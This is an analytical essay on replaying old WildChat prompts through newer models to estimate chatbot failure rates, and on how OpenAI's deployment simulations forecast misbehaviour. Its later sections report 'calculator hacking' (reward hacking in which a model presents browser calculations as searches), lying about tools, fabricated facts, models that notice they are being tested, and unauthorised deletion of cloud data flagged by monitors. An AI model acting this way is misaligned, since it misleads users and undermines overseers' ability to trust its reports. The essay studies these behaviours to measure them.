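The March score of 84.0% seems to conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that GPT-4 was only guessing. The choice of composite numbers probably explains much of the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, so that a model could not use shortcuts such as checking the last digit. The revised study drew from all composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even.

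The revised test did find that GPT-4 had become worse at following an instruction to think step by step. The March version followed the instruction, which raised its score from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version ignored it and usually answered with one word, and the average response length fell from 638 characters to 4. This change matters to anyone who relied on the instruction, but the test does not show that GPT-4 had lost any knowledge of arithmetic.

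Scoring rules caused a similar problem in the study's programming test. The first version counted a response as a success only if the whole text would run as a program. The June version of GPT-4 often added text around its code, and those responses failed even if the code itself was correct.

Giving the older and newer models the same prompts makes a comparison only partly fair, because the result still depends on which prompts the researchers choose and what they count as a failure. Prompts from a log at least reflect what some real users wanted, and they are unlikely to all have the same answer.

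### Future-2K

For Future-2K, Potts and Sudhof chose 2,000 single-turn prompts from a sample of 10,000 WildChat transcripts they had used to develop their labelling method. They sent each prompt to two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, and to two of Anthropic's Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Each model received a minimal system prompt and ran at temperature 0. At that setting, a model always chooses the most likely next piece of text, so repeating the experiment should give similar responses. Potts and Sudhof then labelled the responses with their usual procedure.

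The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original responses to under 10% for the newer models, and the remaining failures were split among the archetypes in similar proportions. With a sample this size, the sampling error on the 41.7% figure is only about two percentage points in either direction.

Of the original responses, 834 failed, compared with fewer than 200 from a newer model. Even if every prompt the newer model failed on was one the old model had also failed on, the newer model succeeded on at least 634 of those 834 prompts, or 76%.

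Three of the four models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also helped label the responses, so they may have labelled their own answers too leniently. GPT-4.1 did not label any responses, and its failure rate also fell below 10%, so this bias is unlikely to explain most of the drop.

The tags give a more detailed picture of what changed. For Sonnet 4.6, Potts and Sudhof report the following rates, among others:

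| Signal tag | Original responses | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic drift | 3.7% | 0% |
| Generating without clarifying | 39.5% | 21.7% |
| Over-delivering | 17.2% | 27.9% |
| Malfunction | 1.5% | 3.5% |

Off-topic drift disappeared. Generating without clarifying (answering an unclear request instead of asking what the user meant) fell by almost half. Over-delivering (giving the user more than they asked for) became more common, although the tagging models often disagree about this tag.

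Sonnet 4.6 over-delivered in 27.9% of its responses but failed in fewer than 10%, so the judge must have accepted most of the responses that did too much. Someone who asks for a synonym and gets a short essay on word choice still gets the synonym. But a user who has to search for it every time might rate these responses lower than the judge did.

### Why did malfunctions rise?

Malfunctions more than doubled, from about 30 responses to about 70. Potts and Sudhof's suggestion that users now expect more from chatbots cannot explain the increase, because both sets of responses answered the same prompts, written in 2023 and 2024. The judging models may be strict, but they applied the same standards to both sets.

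Missing tools are a more plausible cause. Companies now train models to search the web, run code and create files, and these models may try to use tools that are unavailable. If a user asks for a spreadsheet, for example, the response might contain a stray command or a link to a file that does not exist. The original WildChat chatbots had no tools either, but they were probably less likely to act as if they did because they had less training in tool use.

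Longer answers could also cause malfunctions. If the replay limited the length of a response, a model that writes more would reach the limit more often and stop mid-sentence. The increase in over-delivering fits this explanation. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, had such a limit, set at 10,000 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). On 18 questions, Qwen 3.8 Flash reached the limit while reasoning, before it finished its first reply, and every conversation that began with one of those questions failed.

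Temperature 0 is another possible cause, since always choosing the most likely next token can make a model repeat itself. Reading the 70 or so responses with the tag would probably reveal the main cause. If most of them stop abruptly, the cause is the length limit. If most contain broken tool commands, many of these malfunctions would not occur in a product that has the tools.

### The forecast that failures would persist

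Before running Future-2K, Potts and Sudhof tried to predict how better models would perform. In the first version of their paper, they gave Opus 4.6 a sample of 1,044 failing transcripts and asked whether the dynamics behind each failure would persist with a much more capable model. Its answer was yes for 94% of the transcripts.

Opus 4.6 also classified the causes. It attributed only 7% of the failures primarily to a lack of capability, meaning the old model lacked the necessary knowledge or skill. In 91%, the old model's behavior in the conversation was at least a substantial cause. The most common pattern, found in 79% of the failures, was answering when the model should have asked for clarification.

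The 94% is probably not a reliable forecast of how many of these conversations would still fail. The failure rate on the Future-2K prompts fell from 41.7% to below 10%, but it would have fallen only to about 39% if 94% of the failures had persisted.

The two results are not directly comparable. The earlier sample included longer conversations and deliberately contained at least 100 examples of each archetype. It also used a stricter definition of failure, which applied to only 18% of the transcripts in the first version. Some failures in Future-2K may have been easier to fix because they were less serious. But these differences would have to be very large to reconcile 94% with at most 24% in Future-2K.

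The more important difference is that Opus 4.6 was asked about behavior, which can persist without causing a failure. In one of its examples, a user asked whether a newly hired employee in Stockholm would be entitled to parental leave. The chatbot answered yes and confidently described the Swedish system but, according to Opus 4.6, left out a minimum period of employment. Opus 4.6 predicted that a future model might get the rule right but would still give legal advice with too much confidence. If so, the behavior would persist, but the user would get the right answer.

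The tags from Future-2K show the same thing on a larger scale. Sonnet 4.6 still answered without asking for clarification in 21.7% of its responses, more than twice its failure rate, so at least half of those responses must have passed. A better model can correctly guess what the user wants in many cases where an older one would have guessed wrong.

The forecast was partly right about the habit but badly wrong if taken as a prediction of the failure rate. Potts and Sudhof wrote that failure rates would change as models improved, and they considered what would happen if ChatGPT's rate fell to 1%, so they did not claim that it would stay high. They also warned that the 94% came from a single model's ratings and suggested testing it on newer models.

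Opus 4.6's forecasts did not seem very informative. It predicted that between 89% and 97% of failures of each type would persist, and 90% of all its answers were "probably yes". Its forecast was almost the same for chatbots that contradicted themselves as for those that misunderstood the request.

### A baseline that does not fit

The original failure rate in Future-2K, 41.7%, is surprisingly low. Of the 100,000 transcripts, 63% had a single turn and 62,557 contained a failure. If the single-turn transcripts had failed at the Future-2K rate, they would account for about 26,300 of the failed transcripts. The remaining 36,300 would have to come from the 37,000 longer conversations, 98% of which would have failed.

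Other figures from Potts and Sudhof rule this out. Single-turn transcripts contain almost no visible failures, so nearly all of the 13,189 transcripts with visible or mixed failures must have had several turns. These make up half of the failures in multi-turn transcripts, since the other 50% are invisible. The total is therefore about 26,400 failures, or 71% of multi-turn transcripts. That leaves about 36,200 failures among the 63,000 single-turn transcripts, or 57% of them.

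| Assumption | Single-turn failure rate | Multi-turn failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The Future-2K baseline is typical | 41.7% | 98% |
| Half of multi-turn failures are invisible | 57% | 71% |

Both rows give an overall rate of 63%, but only the second is consistent with the other results. The old models therefore seem to have failed much less often on the Future-2K prompts than on single-turn prompts in general. A gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be chance in a random sample of 2,000.

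The viral Midjourney prompt may explain this. It made up about a quarter of the earlier transcripts in the sample that Potts and Sudhof used to study users' skill. If it also made up a quarter of the single-turn transcripts here, and the old models failed on it every time, the failure rate without it would be (57 − 25) ÷ 75, or 43%, which is close to the Future-2K baseline. But a random selection of prompts would have included the Midjourney prompt about as often as the full sample did, so this explanation works only if the selection for Future-2K left out most of the copies, for example by removing near-duplicates.

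The development sample may also have differed from the 100,000 transcripts in some other way. Potts and Sudhof have published the paper's code and data. The simplest check would be to find the 2,000 original transcripts and compare their topics, lengths and labels with those of the other single-turn transcripts.

If the Future-2K prompts are unusually easy, newer models would probably fail more often on a typical set. Suppose they cut the failure rate in the same proportion, but from 57% instead of 41.7%. The rate would then fall to just under 14%, compared with just under 10% in Future-2K. That would still be a large improvement, but the remaining failures would be about a third more common than in Future-2K.

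### What happens after the first response

Future-2K has no real or simulated users to answer a model's questions, which makes it hard to give a model proper credit for asking one. If someone types "write a speech for Saturday", a good response might be to ask what the occasion is. A real user would answer, and the next response could be much better. A single-turn replay ends with the question, and the judge may decide that the model did not deliver what the user wanted. A model that guesses can therefore do better in the replay than one that asks, even if users would prefer the question.

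Researchers can let another model play the user, as *PersonaChatBench* does with GPT-6 Luna, to see how long a conversation takes as well as how it ends. Six OpenAI models took the top six places on the benchmark's measure of how well models met users' needs. They also had the shortest conversations, averaging between 2.03 and 2.73 responses. But GPT-6 Luna, which is also from OpenAI, judged the conversations too, so it may have favored models that write as it does. A simulated user can also be more patient, or easier to satisfy, than the person who wrote the original prompt.

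### The API and the product

Future-2K used the API instead of the finished chatbots. WildChat's original responses also came through the API, so this matters less when comparing old and new models than when using the new failure rate to estimate how often ChatGPT or Claude fails in daily use. A chatbot with web search can check facts that the model alone would get wrong, but it can also misread the pages it finds.

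Researchers can replay prompts through the products themselves. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of beginners who used chatbots to make charts, took the opening prompts from 60 ChatGPT sessions and entered them in the normal interfaces of Gemini and Claude with the default settings. Three people coded the responses independently and resolved their disagreements. This method avoids the API and the AI judge, but it is slow, and 60 prompts can reveal only large differences in the failure rate. If 10% of the responses failed, chance alone could easily produce a figure anywhere from about 4% to 20%.

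### Old prompts and new tasks

The Future-2K prompts date from 2023 and early 2024, which can distort the comparison. For example, a user who asked for the newest phone in 2023 may have received an answer that was correct then but is now out of date. If the judge ignores the date of the conversation, it could count this answer as a factual error and make the old model look worse than it was.

Other prompts may favor the old model, since people learn how to phrase requests for the chatbot they have. The computer scientist Kathy McKeown told Scientific American that people have to write their prompts differently when the model changes. A replay gives the newer model prompts worded for its predecessor, so the results leave out any improvement that would come from users adapting to the new model.

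The largest gap is in the tasks. Many people now use models as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) tested eight recent models on four projects and found that 258 of their 480 replies (54%) failed. Failure rates ranged from 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 82% for Claude Opus 5. In six of the eight models, replies that followed three or more turns of tool use failed more often than replies that followed no tool use.

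This 54% covers different failures from those in Future-2K, so it does not mean that models have become worse. It shows that a model can answer most old single-turn prompts well and still fail often at the work people now give it. Nearly half of the agents' replies left out information that the person needed. A 2023 prompt that asks for a poem or a definition cannot reveal this problem, because it depends on what the agent did before it replied.

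Published WildChat replays also appear to lack models from late 2026. In June 2026, Sheahan and Carroll published results for 10,000 WildChat prompts and 15 models from four companies. *PersonaChatBench* was already testing Claude Opus 5.5 in October. Running the 2,000 Future-2K prompts through a late-2026 model would be fairly simple and would show whether the failure rate is still falling or has leveled off.

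### Models that have seen the prompts

WildChat has been public since 2024, so companies and researchers can train models on it. This creates a risk of contamination, where a model's training data include the prompts later used to test it. A model will probably answer a prompt it was trained on better than a similar new prompt, so contamination would make its failure rate lower in a replay than in real use.

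Feuer and Hegde (2025) show how easily this can happen in *WILDCHAT-50M*. They had more than 50 downloadable open-weight models write new responses to the conversations in WildChat's first release. They then built a training set, Re-Wild, two thirds of which is 246,750 WildChat conversations with responses from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A small Llama model trained on Re-Wild did better on average across nine benchmarks than the same model trained on several other well-known sets.

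Replaying WildChat prompts through that Llama model would test it partly on its own training data. It is unknown whether the four models in Future-2K have the same problem, because their developers do not publish full lists of their training data. Contamination probably can't explain the whole drop from 41.7%, since the models would have had to learn good answers to a very large share of the prompts, but it could make the remaining failure rate look too low.

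Release dates make it possible to check for contamination. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 in April 2025, four months before the second WildChat release made new conversations public, so the model could not have learned those conversations from the public dataset. If it fails about as often on them as on similar prompts from the first release, contamination is probably a small problem. If it fails much more often on them, the Future-2K result is too optimistic. The comparison would need to match prompts by topic and difficulty, because WildChat's users also changed between the two releases.

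WildChat-50M, which Feuer and Hegde made to study training data, is also a replay. It contains responses from open-weight models released between July 2023 and November 2024, each of which answered more than a million conversations. Researchers could label a sample of these responses to track how the failure rate changed across those 16 months of releases, without generating any new responses.

Researchers comparing old and new models would need to account for technical differences. Feuer and Hegde allowed between 2,048 and 20,000 tokens for the conversation and response together, depending on the model. An older model with a small limit could fail on a long conversation because it ran out of tokens. The largest models also ran with less precise numbers to save memory, which may have slightly affected their answers.

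### Comparing responses prompt by prompt

Replaying a prompt gives researchers a pair of responses, one from each model. Comparing only the models' overall failure rates discards much of this information. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to count how many numbers in a range had a certain mathematical property, its accuracy rose 17.6 percentage points, from 30.6% in March to 48.2% in June, but 77.2% of its answers had changed. Some of the new answers were correct, some replaced one wrong answer with another, and some may have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

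For failure labels, each prompt has one of four possible outcomes:

| | New response succeeds | New response fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old response succeeds** | No change | New failure (c) |
| **Old response fails** | Fixed failure (b) | No change |

If there are n prompts, the failure rate falls by (b − c) ÷ n. The prompts on which both models succeed or both fail do not affect the difference. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other two groups and asks whether b and c are further apart than chance would explain:

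χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the two models were equally likely to fail, a result above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time. When b and c are small, researchers should use an exact version of the test, which calculates how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven.

In a replay, two models' responses are rarely independent, because a hard prompt is hard for most models. Feuer and Hegde also found that different models' responses to the same prompt are unusually similar. The usual test for two separate samples assumes independence, so if two models tend to fail on the same prompts, it overestimates the role of chance and can miss a real difference between them.

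Suppose one model fails on 180 of 2,000 prompts (9%) and another on 150 (7.5%). A test for separate samples gives a probability of about 9% that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, so most researchers would not call it a clear difference. But if 120 of the prompts are failures for both models, the first model alone fails on 60 and the second alone on 30. McNemar's test then gives (60 − 30)² ÷ 90 = 10, and the probability falls to about 0.2%.

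The choice of test makes no practical difference for the drop from 41.7% to under 10%. It matters when researchers compare successive versions of a model or rank the newer models, whose failure rates are much closer together. The number of new failures, c, is also useful apart from the test. If a company replaces a model and fixes 100 old failures but breaks 60 requests that used to work, the overall failure rate still falls.

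Templated prompts violate the assumption in McNemar's test that each prompt is a separate piece of evidence. If 500 of the 2,000 prompts are versions of the Midjourney prompt, a single improvement in how a model handles that prompt can count as 500 fixed failures. Researchers can count each group of near-copies once, or at least check whether the result holds without them.

The test also cannot separate lasting improvements from lucky responses. Some old failures would disappear if the old model answered the same prompt again, or if the judge labelled the same response again. Researchers could measure how many by replaying the prompts through the old model too, but this is often impossible because companies have withdrawn it by the time a newer model arrives.

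The test shows a clear rise in malfunctions even without the individual pairs. The old responses had 30 malfunctions and Sonnet 4.6's had 70, so χ² depends only on how many prompts caused both models to malfunction. If none did, χ² is (70 − 30)² ÷ 100 = 16. If all 30 of the old malfunctions occurred again, χ² is 40² ÷ 40 = 40. Either way, the increase is too large to dismiss as chance, unless many of the malfunctions came from copies of the same prompt.

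## Whether public logs predict failure rates in real use

Outside researchers can replay WildChat prompts through a new model, but they cannot see how often that model fails for its actual users. OpenAI has production data that shows this, and in 2026 its researchers compared that data with replays twice, first using prompts from ChatGPT's recent logs and then prompts from WildChat.

### Deployment simulation

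Williams and colleagues use a version of replay that they call deployment simulation. Before a release, they replay prefixes from recent ChatGPT conversations through the new model and use the rate at which it misbehaves as their forecast. After the release, they compare the forecast with the rate they measure in the new model's real conversations.

They track lying about tools, among other behaviors, in which a model misreports what a tool returned or invents a result. GPT-5.2 did this in 65 of every 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted a rate of 198 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207.

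GPT-5 Thinking grades both sets of responses with the same instructions, which makes the rates comparable. But if it labels a harmless habit as misbehavior, it will do so in both sets, and the forecast will still look accurate. The comparison therefore tests whether replayed prompts can stand in for new conversations, not whether the labels are right.

The production data also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. They include about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.

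Real prompts contain few signs that a model is being tested. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of conventional tests.

Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns instead of one, but in early experiments this did not meaningfully improve the forecasts. Stopping after one response may therefore matter less than it seems, at least for the behaviors they track.

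### The registered predictions for GPT-5.4

Researchers can make a method look better than it is by choosing how to score it after they see the results. To prevent this, Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They made three predictions:

- The simulation would be more accurate than assuming that every rate stayed where it was under GPT-5.2.
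- It would be more accurate than estimates from "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that OpenAI selected because earlier models had handled them badly.
- No new kind of misbehavior would appear in more than about 0.003% of responses.

After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the outcomes could not have influenced the new forecasts. But the forecasts the team scored were not strictly made before release.

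The actual rates came from about 700,000 conversations between March 12 and March 26. The table compares some of them with the forecast rates, per 100,000 responses. The error is the larger rate divided by the smaller, so a forecast of either half or twice the actual rate has an error of 2×.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× |
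| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× |

The first prediction failed. The simulation did better than the no-change assumption for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. For a forecast p and K failures in N responses, the score is

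−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] ÷ N

A lower score is better because it means the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Common failures affect the average most. The simulation's forecast for lying about tools improved its score a lot, but its forecast for fabricated facts worsened it by slightly more. It predicted that the rate of fabricated facts would fall by half, but the rate rose by a fifth.

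The evidence for the second prediction is modest. The simulation was more accurate than the challenging prompts in six of nine categories. After seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in how it had calculated the challenging-prompt estimates. Correcting it made those estimates more accurate and raised the p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues therefore do not treat the final result as confirmation.

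The third prediction held. The team's automated search found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's conversations. This conclusion assumes the search detects anything that appears at least ten times.

### Direction and size of the errors

Researchers may only need to know whether a rate will rise or fall to tell whether models are improving. Williams and colleagues checked this for nine kinds of disallowed content over three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. In 13 of the 27 cases, the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 cases involve GPT-5.4, and the rest come from retrospective analyses of earlier releases.

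The simulation did much worse on smaller changes, predicting the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases, compared with 9 for the challenging prompts. With so few cases, neither result is clearly better than chance.

The forecasts of the rates themselves were usually close. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the median error was 1.5×, although the largest errors were roughly ten times that. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

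To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and prompts were the same, so any gap between the replay's rates and GPT-5.4's actual rates had to come from the technical setup. The setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, predictions for GPT-5.4 based on prompts from GPT-5.2's users would have been off by at most about 2.5×.

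This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use older prompts, but less so for outside researchers, who have to work through the API. OpenAI had difficulty reproducing its own product, and outsiders know much less about the product's instructions, tools and safety filters.

### Replacing private logs with WildChat

Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 random conversations from WildChat's first release and had five OpenAI models write new final responses. The models were o3 and the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses for 19 kinds of misbehavior. Sheahan and Carroll then compared the results with production rates, which they estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model.

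WildChat's prompts were two to three years old, but the failure rates estimated from them were still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that these estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT prompts.

Individual estimates can be much further off. For all five models, 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of 11 (1.04 orders of magnitude) of the production rate. If the WildChat estimate is 10 per 100,000, the production rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 110 per 100,000.

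The correlation between WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and the best-fitting line on a logarithmic scale had a slope of 1.2. A slope of 1 would mean the rates rise in proportion, while 1.2 means that a tenfold difference in one rate goes with about a 16-fold difference in the other.

A correlation of 0.65 is weak evidence about trends, because it combines all 19 categories, and some kinds of misbehavior are thousands of times more common than others. A log could produce a good correlation just by showing that extremist content is rarer than concealed uncertainty, even if it did not reveal differences between old and new models.

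The ranking of models within each category is more relevant. Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models by their WildChat rates and again by their production rates. The average rank correlation across 18 categories was 0.57, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. That is far better than chance, but it still means many pairs of models were in the wrong order. For comparison, swapping the first and third models in a ranking of five gives a correlation of 0.6 and puts three of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

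Williams and colleagues compared models two at a time, using WildChat to predict which had the lower failure rate in production. The predictions were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results may be better than an outside researcher would get. Sheahan and Carroll ran the WildChat prompts through the same safety systems they used to measure production rates, which outsiders cannot do. All five models also came from OpenAI, as did those in WildChat. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear whether WildChat works as well for other companies' models.

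The test also leaves out the much more common failures that Potts and Sudhof count. Fabricating facts, the most common misbehavior in GPT-5.4's production data, occurred in only 0.32% of responses. Nobody has published a comparison of WildChat with production data for ordinary wrong or unhelpful answers, so it is unknown how accurately WildChat predicts their rate.

### Tools and hidden reasoning

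WildChat predicted failure rates least accurately for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most connected to agentic use. These are calculator hacking, lying about tools, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work and promising to work in the background. The prediction errors for these categories were about 37 times as large as those for the other categories.

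A few very large errors probably account for most of that gap. These six categories are among the eight misalignment categories, along with needless confirmation and claims of real-world experiences. The average error across all eight was 3.6×, which would be impossible if the typical agentic estimate were off by a factor of 37 or more.

The production data in this test came from ChatGPT, where most use is still ordinary conversation. WildChat would probably be even less useful for predicting failures in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. To simulate Codex sessions, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of earlier tool results. A judge did no better than chance at telling the real sessions from the simulated ones. Without the extra material, which outside researchers do not have, the judge guessed wrong only 11.6%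 of the time.

Researchers who rely on public logs usually cannot see a model's full reasoning. OpenAI's grader uses that reasoning to look for misalignment, so Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat test with it hidden. The average error for the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which is understandable because a confident answer does not show whether the model's reasoning contained doubts. In the smaller set of models that Williams and colleagues tested, hiding the reasoning raised the average error from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance.

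### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a good test of old prompts because the behavior did not exist when people wrote them. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for information. If someone asked for 17% of 2,340, for example, the model could enter the calculation into the browser tool and present the answer, 397.8, as something it had looked up. The answer is correct, so the user would have no reason to suspect that the model hadn't searched for it.

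OpenAI describes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards in training without doing what its developers wanted. Williams and colleagues found that their automated search would have caught it before GPT-5.1's release if they had been using it then. Sheahan and Carroll also found the behavior using WildChat, at a rate similar to that in production. The old responses contained nothing like it, so the behavior must have come from the new model.

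The same behavior also produced the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. Even with recent ChatGPT prompts, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to the setup. The actual rate had tripled since GPT-5.2, but a company that trusted the forecast would have believed it had almost eliminated the problem.

An outside researcher who replays conversations through a bare API could miss calculator hacking altogether. The models would have no browser tool to misuse, so the measured rate would be zero for every model.

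### Comparing models from different companies

Sheahan and Carroll compared 15 models from four companies by sending 10,000 WildChat prompts to each model through its API. They used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any response containing something it judged misaligned, rather than using OpenAI's categories, because companies have different rules about acceptable content.

The results ranked models in almost the same order as published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that audits models through artificial conversations and looks for serious problems such as deception and resistance to oversight. Across the 11 models that both methods covered, the rank correlation was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

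This is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday conversations. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but do not know which is correct. Everyday prompts may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that carries over to more serious situations. Or Petri's overall score may depend heavily on ordinary problems such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case both methods may mainly measure a model's general quality.

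The second explanation seems at least as likely. Newer models tend to score better on both measures, and that alone would make the two measures rank models similarly. Comparing WildChat with only Petri's most serious scenarios would be more informative. Whichever explanation is right, Petri's scores do not come from production data, so this agreement does not show that WildChat predicts how often the 15 models fail in real use.

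The judge may also favor OpenAI's models, as Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge. It did not know which model had written each response, but OpenAI's models follow similar policies. Using o3 as the judge reversed only 5 of the 105 pairs, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias. A judge from another company would be a better check.

### When a biased estimate can still show a trend

An estimate that can be off by a factor of three cannot show on its own that a failure rate has fallen by a factor of 1.5. Suppose a company reports that its old model failed in 60 of every 100,000 responses, and a WildChat replay of the new model gives 40. The new model's actual rate could be from about 13 to 120 per 100,000.

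Replaying the same prompts through both models can solve this problem. If r is a model's real failure rate and b is the factor by which the replay distorts it, the replay measures b × r. Comparing two models gives

measured change = (b_new ÷ b_old) × (r_new ÷ r_old)

If the replay finds the same fraction b of each model's failures, b cancels in the ratio of their measured failure rates. Suppose the real rate falls from 60 to 40. If the replay finds a third of each model's failures, the measured rate falls from 20 to 13.3, which is still a 1.5-fold fall. But if it finds a third of the old model's failures and half of the new model's, the measured rate is 20 for both, and the replay misses the improvement.

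OpenAI now relies on this kind of cancellation. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with the old model's production rate.

In the figures that Williams and colleagues published for nine kinds of disallowed content, the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 was off by a median factor of about 1.5. The simulated change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was closer, with a median error of about 1.25×. For harassment, the simulation underestimated the rate for both models, so the errors partly cancelled and the error fell from 1.7× to 1.2×. But the actual rate rose by only 13%, which was less than the remaining error, so the simulation still got the direction of the change wrong.

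The errors do not always cancel. For extremism, the actual rate rose more than fivefold but the simulated rate rose by only about 60%, so the comparison was off by as much as the forecast. These figures come from recent ChatGPT prompts, and nobody has published the same calculation for WildChat. But a method that picks the better of two models 63.9% of the time has errors that differ from model to model.

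Errors in a replay are most likely to cancel out when the two models being compared are similar and the replay treats them alike. They are less likely to cancel out when the new model depends on tools that the replay lacks, or when people start using it for different tasks. A replay of WildChat prompts is therefore more trustworthy for large changes in ordinary conversation than for small changes or agentic work.

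### How many responses rare failures require

Even a perfectly realistic replay can miss a rare failure by chance. If a model fails once in every 100,000 responses on average, a sample of 100,000 will contain no failures 37% of the time. A researcher who sees one failure from the old model and none from the new one could wrongly conclude that the company had fixed the problem.

The production rates are uncertain for the same reason. In 200,000 conversations, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses will appear about twice on average, but it could easily appear anywhere from zero to five times. Some of the disagreement between WildChat and production data on rare failures is therefore due to chance.

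Measuring a change in the failure rate takes far more data than finding a single failure. The table shows roughly how many responses researchers need from each model for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold fall in the rate, using separate samples and the usual 5% significance level.

| Old model's failure rate | Responses needed per model |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,100 |
| 60 in 100,000 | 196,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 11.8 million |

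A sample of 2,000 prompts is therefore large enough to track a failure that affects a tenth of responses. Harassment occurred in about 60 of every 100,000 responses, so even the 100,000 conversations that Sheahan and Carroll used would often be too few to detect a fall of this size. For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses, the full version of WildChat-4.8M, with 4.7 million conversations, would be just large enough to detect a fall by half and too small to detect a smaller one.

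Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce these numbers, but only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. Researchers could also replay more of the prompts that are likely to cause a failure, then correct for oversampling them. Williams and colleagues suggest this for future work, though it cannot find failures that no prompt in the log would trigger.

Large changes are easier to detect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A monitor flagged serious misbehavior, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. That is a fall of 53%, which chance is very unlikely to explain. But with so few cases, the true fall could be from about 30% to 70%.

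### Forecasts in later system cards

A system card is the safety report that a company publishes with a new model. If OpenAI regularly published forecasts in these cards and later reported the outcomes, outsiders could see whether its simulations were becoming more reliable. Williams and colleagues argue for this in a forum post about their paper, writing that safety tests should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has published several forecasts but has reported the outcomes of few of them.

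In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of responses would comply with its harassment policy, which implies 46.6 violations per 100,000. Williams and colleagues later reported an actual rate of 63.4 per 100,000, about 1.4 times the estimate. Their revised forecast in April, from the simulation meant to be more realistic, was 36.5, which was further off.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) forecast 56 harassment violations per 100,000 responses and warned that the estimates sometimes had significant biases. The GPT-5.6 card, released in July, did not compare this or the other forecasts with the outcomes. OpenAI said it had changed its simulation too much for a fair comparison and promised to prioritize such comparisons in future cards.

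In the same card, OpenAI forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of its forecast for GPT-5.5 in the earlier card. Most of that drop probably came from those changes in method, because OpenAI found no significant difference in harassment when it ran both models through the new simulation.

The GPT-5.6 card reports, instead of a scorecard, how closely the new simulation reproduces GPT-5.5's production rates when it replays GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misalignment. This helps check the setup, but it is easier than forecasting because the model and its users are already known.

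In one rough comparison with real use, a simulation of employees' coding sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously harmful actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then saw increases of similar size when employees used the model, although the card does not give a forecast and an outcome for each category.

The GPT-6 Astra card, published in September, has a simulation of coding sessions but no section that forecasts failure rates in ChatGPT or scores earlier forecasts. The coding simulation seems less realistic than the ChatGPT one. Astra's reasoning showed signs of treating the session as a possible test in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 0.76% for the mix of models in the original sessions. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either Astra or Sol showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

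## Comparing conversations from different periods

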